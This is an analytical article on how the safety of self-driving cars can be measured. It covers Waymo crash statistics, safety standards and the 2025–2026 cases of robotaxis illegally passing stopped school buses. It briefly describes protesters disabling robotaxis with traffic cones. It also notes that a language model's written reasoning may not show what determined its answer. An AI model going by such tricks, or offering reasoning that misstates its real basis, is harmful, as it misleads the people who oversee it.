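In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driving deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to travel 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving constantly at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Even then, the developers could conclude only that their cars are probably no worse than people. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion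 miles of driving.

In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach. Waymo reported nearly 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, and the total has probably passed 275 million since. Those miles include two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a queue of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit and killed him. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the fatality rate for human drivers includes such deaths too. With two deaths, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 6.3/*n*, so the required distance becomes 578 million miles, and any further death would increase it.

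### Waymo's crash rates

Less severe crashes are much more common, so researchers can draw conclusions about them sooner. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of crashes covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police reports and traffic counts for ordinary passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas.

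Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% lower (87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. If the true reduction were 39%, the cars would have about four times as many serious crashes as they would with a reduction of 85%. A 39% reduction would still be a large improvement.

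Waymo employees wrote the study, which is a reason for caution, but the company has to report crashes to the US government and publishes its data for others to check. Insurance claims provide another check, and they are less affected by crashes that other drivers cause because they depend on who is liable. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo jointly reported two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from Swiss Re's records for human drivers.

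A more serious criticism is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The study therefore suggests that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries on those streets, but it doesn't establish that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so comparing minor crash rates requires an estimate of how many are missing.

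Philip Koopman argues that a low average crash rate is not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe, because it may hide negligent driving or extra risk for a particular group. Waymo's cars had low crash rates while some of them were illegally passing stopped school buses.

### Why the rate may change

Strictly, a software update creates a different system. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, a single version would need 69 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles, and companies update their software far more often. They can argue that most of the code is unchanged and that the new version passes the old tests. This argument is often reasonable, but the evidence then depends on it as well as on the miles.

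A self-driving car meets a different mix of situations in a new city or on a new type of road. Waymo opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025, so its earlier record on surface streets provides little evidence about crashes at motorway speeds. Earlier driving still provides some evidence about familiar situations, such as passing a parked van, but not about snow if the cars have never driven in it.

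The behaviour of people around the car can change too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would immobilise it, and they shared the trick online. No one could have predicted from earlier miles how often this would happen. Failures can also occur together, as when the power cut stranded many Waymo cars in one evening, but the 3/*n* bound assumes that they don't.

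More simulation does not remove these problems. Sifakis says that simulated miles have no technical value as a measure of safety unless the developer can explain how they correspond to real ones. He also criticises testing mainly the hardest scenes on the assumption that a car that passes them will manage easier ones. In simulation, AI drivers sometimes passed a difficult scene but failed after testers made it easier by removing a vehicle or increasing the distances.

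*IDDMBSE* proposes requiring a design to pass mathematical verification and simulated tests, and then monitoring it in use. The combination is sensible because each method can catch errors that the others miss. But if all three use the same list of actors, they can all miss an actor that isn't on it, such as a delivery robot.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two standards that address hazards developers have not yet thought of. It covers harm that a car causes when nothing in it is broken, such as when a sensor misreads a scene or the designers overlooked a situation. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked van is a known hazard, while a delivery robot on a ramp is an unknown one until somebody thinks of it or a car meets one.

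Under the standard, developers test known hazards directly and look for unknown ones through varied road driving, simulation and analysis. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can't count the hazards they haven't found, but they can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. Using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, they can divide the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 50 types have occurred only once, the next unusual event has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a new type. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous that event would be.

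UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that developers must consider, but doesn't set a number of test miles. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in use, such as how often pedestrians appear closer than developers expected. They must revise the safety case when the measurements contradict it.

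This handles unknown actors better than a fixed list of tests does, because it assumes that the list is incomplete. But it relies heavily on judgement. A company can base a persuasive argument on an assumption that neither its engineers nor the independent assessors think to question, and a crash may be the first evidence that the assumption is wrong.

### Testing what a system knows

Sifakis doubts that any amount of observed behaviour is enough. He distinguishes behavioural properties, which an observer can judge from a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which depend on what the system knows and how it uses that knowledge. If a car runs a red light, an observer can't tell whether it has no rule about red lights or has one and gave priority to something else. In Sifakis's notation, an agent *x* acts irresponsibly if it does *a* while knowing that its own norms prohibit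 *a*:

does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬right(*x*, do(*x*, *a*), *N*))

Here *N* is the set of norms in its knowledge base. Testing this formula requires inspecting the knowledge base as well as observing the car.

His best example is the human driving test. Half an hour on the road is a tiny sample, but the examiner can assume that the candidate understands what a child is and why hitting one is terrible. A machine that drives equally well for half an hour may lack this understanding, so its result is much weaker evidence of how it will drive in situations outside the test.

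Investigators can check what information a rule-based system had. They could read what Uber's software had recorded about the woman in Tempe and establish that it assigned no goal to a pedestrian crossing there. A learned network has no such record. Researchers can often detect information in its internal signals, but that doesn't prove the network used the information to decide. A language model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it may not describe what determined the answer.

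Experiments can narrow this gap more than Sifakis allows. By hiding the meaning of traffic signs, Smirnova and colleagues obtained good evidence that PlanT-2 had used them, although they observed only its behaviour. Testers could do the same with pedestrians, for example by removing a pedestrian from a scene but keeping the other cars that had stopped for her. They could also take a test scene that a car has passed, make it easier, and check that the car still passes. These tests would reveal some of the inconsistencies that worry Sifakis, without requiring access to a knowledge base. However, they can cover only a finite number of changes, and only those that testers think to make.

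Sifakis concludes that nobody should use systems without verifiable cognitive properties where trust is essential. This seems too strict for robotaxis. If Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries, keeping them off the road until researchers can verify what they know would also lead to injuries. His other objection is that a machine cannot be punished. That is true, but the company that runs it can still be held responsible, as Cruise was when California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after its robotaxi dragged the pedestrian.

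## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. Some of Waymo's robotaxis kept breaking this simple rule, despite their low crash rates. In 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin began to report the cars driving past stopped buses. Official documents show how some of these failures happened.

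### What the rule requires

Texas law is fairly exact about when drivers must stop for a school bus. Section 545.066 of the Transportation Code applies when a bus has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student and its visual signal is on. Drivers approaching from either direction must stop before they reach the bus. They may not go on until the bus moves, its driver signals them to proceed, or the visual signal is off. Drivers don't have to stop for a bus on the other side of a divided road, but a left-turn lane alone doesn't count as a divide.

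To obey this, a car's software has to answer several questions:

| Part of the rule | What the car has to work out |
|---|---|
| School bus | Is this a school bus, or a city bus or a yellow lorry? |
| Stopped for a student | Is the bus loading, even if it hides every child? |
| Visual signal on | Are the lights flashing? One image may catch a lamp between flashes |
| Either direction, unless divided | Does a barrier or median separate the car from the bus? |
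| Until the bus moves, its driver signals or the signal is off | Has any of these happened yet? Does a raised hand mean "go" or "wait"? |

Handling a stopped school bus is nearly all perception and inference. The decision is one of the simplest in driving, because the car only has to stay where it is. It becomes harder if there is also a reason to move, such as getting out of a bus's way.

### From Atlanta to the recall

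In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered briefly right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove away along its entire left side. In doing so it passed close to students who were getting off.

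Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district had counted 19 by 20 November. The district wrote that in one case, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when students get on and off buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

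Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The recall formally recorded an update that all of the cars already had, so none had to visit a workshop. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company should recognise "when our behavior should be better", and the company pointed out that nobody had been injured. It also believed that the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

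Five of Austin's first 19 violations happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about a software update. The company was still installing the update that month, so some of those cars may have had the old software. Old software probably doesn't explain the 20th violation, which the district announced on 1 December. In December, Waymo tested its software using the district's own buses, but the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another case on 25 March.

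In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what evidence of law-breaking should make a company suspend its service, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have narrowed their operating domain and cost Waymo some business, but it would have worked whatever was causing the violations.

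### The question to remote assistance

The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, examined one of the January violations in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane but no physical divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

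A Waymo with nobody inside, travelling the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

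The car had stopped correctly, and it set off again after a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or what they could see. The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

The account also leaves open whether the car's software had detected the stop arms. If it had, a written rule could have kept the car stopped regardless of the assistant's answer. Otherwise, the assistant was the only protection left.

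A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends an empty car past children instead of delaying it for a minute. Suppose Waymo's cars ask this question 500 times a day about buses that really are loading, and assistants wrongly answer "No" once in 1,000 times. A car would then illegally pass a loading bus every two days. Waymo could make this rarer by requiring a second person to confirm every "No", but cars would wait longer. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

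### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" occurred after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

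A recall query is an investigation that can lead to another recall, not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The districts' published counts probably omit many of the incidents NHTSA counted, since by January they included 25 incidents up to 20 November and only about five after it.

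Even if most incidents came after the fix, they may have become less frequent. The period before the fix covers about 13 weeks of the school year, and the period after it covers about 35. If NHTSA had counted 39 incidents before and 70 after, almost two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from three a week to two. The finding does show that the fix did not end the violations.

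Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Still, several months of school without a citation, in a city whose buses carry cameras, would be a real improvement.

### What the record supports

The best-documented explanation for the autumn violations is a fault in prediction and planning, which Waymo itself described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With that version, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. After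 the fix, clearing the path no longer took priority over staying stopped.

A similar conflict caused the rule-based car to pass the ambulance. According to Waymo, the features for getting out of the way had not caused this problem with school buses before August, so miles driven with earlier versions could not have revealed it.

Waymo's explanation fits cars that slowed or stopped and then left, since they must have detected something to stop for. But if any of the six Atlanta cases happened before the August release, that release can't have caused it. Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The explanation also doesn't account for the violations after the fix, unless the fix was incomplete.

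There is less evidence that the cars failed to detect the buses or their signals. In Atlanta the bus may at first have blocked the car's view of the stop arm, since the car approached from the right, but the car then drove directly past the arm. On East Oltorf Street the car's request for confirmation suggests that its software had low confidence in what it had detected, but Waymo may have designed the car to request confirmation in such cases at any confidence level.

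A lack of training data is a possible explanation, but none of these documents mentions it. The tests on Austin's buses don't show whether it was the cause, because Waymo could have used them to collect examples for a network or to check a written rule. The human error on 12 January is well documented, but it explains only one violation. The public record doesn't yet support any explanation for most of the incidents after the fix.

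### Written or learned

Waymo describes its system as a hybrid in which other software can check a learned model's path, but this doesn't show which parts failed. Waymo didn't state in its recall report whether engineers wrote the features for getting out of the way or a network learned them, or how the new prediction method works. Either could be written by hand or learned. A network can learn from recordings to make room for buses, and engineers can write predictions by hand, as they did for PDM-Closed.

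Knowing this would help engineers repair the system, but neither method would be solely responsible for the violations. By Waymo's account, they came from new predictions combined with an old priority. A car built entirely from written rules could have the same conflict, and one that only imitated people could learn to pass stopped buses from drivers like the five who did so on East Oltorf Street.

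The episode shows the value of being able to trace a decision. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, its engineers identified the cause in October, and the first cars received the fix on 5 November, just over six weeks after that first case was picked up. Waymo could describe the faulty priority in a few sentences. The incidents since then give reason to doubt that it was the only fault.

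### Comparison with human drivers

State school-transport officials estimate from a yearly survey that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times per school year. But people drive far more than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Those counts are needed to work out how often the cars broke the law. If the 24 violations in Austin came from 2,400 encounters, the rate would be 1%, but if they came from 240,000, it would be 0.01%. Waymo's safety board considered the rates at which human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give those rates or Waymo's own.

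The figures for human drivers have the same gap, because bus cameras record the drivers who pass but not those who wait. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. The NTSB's account doesn't include the number of drivers who stopped and waited, so nobody can work out the human violation rate even for that one bus.
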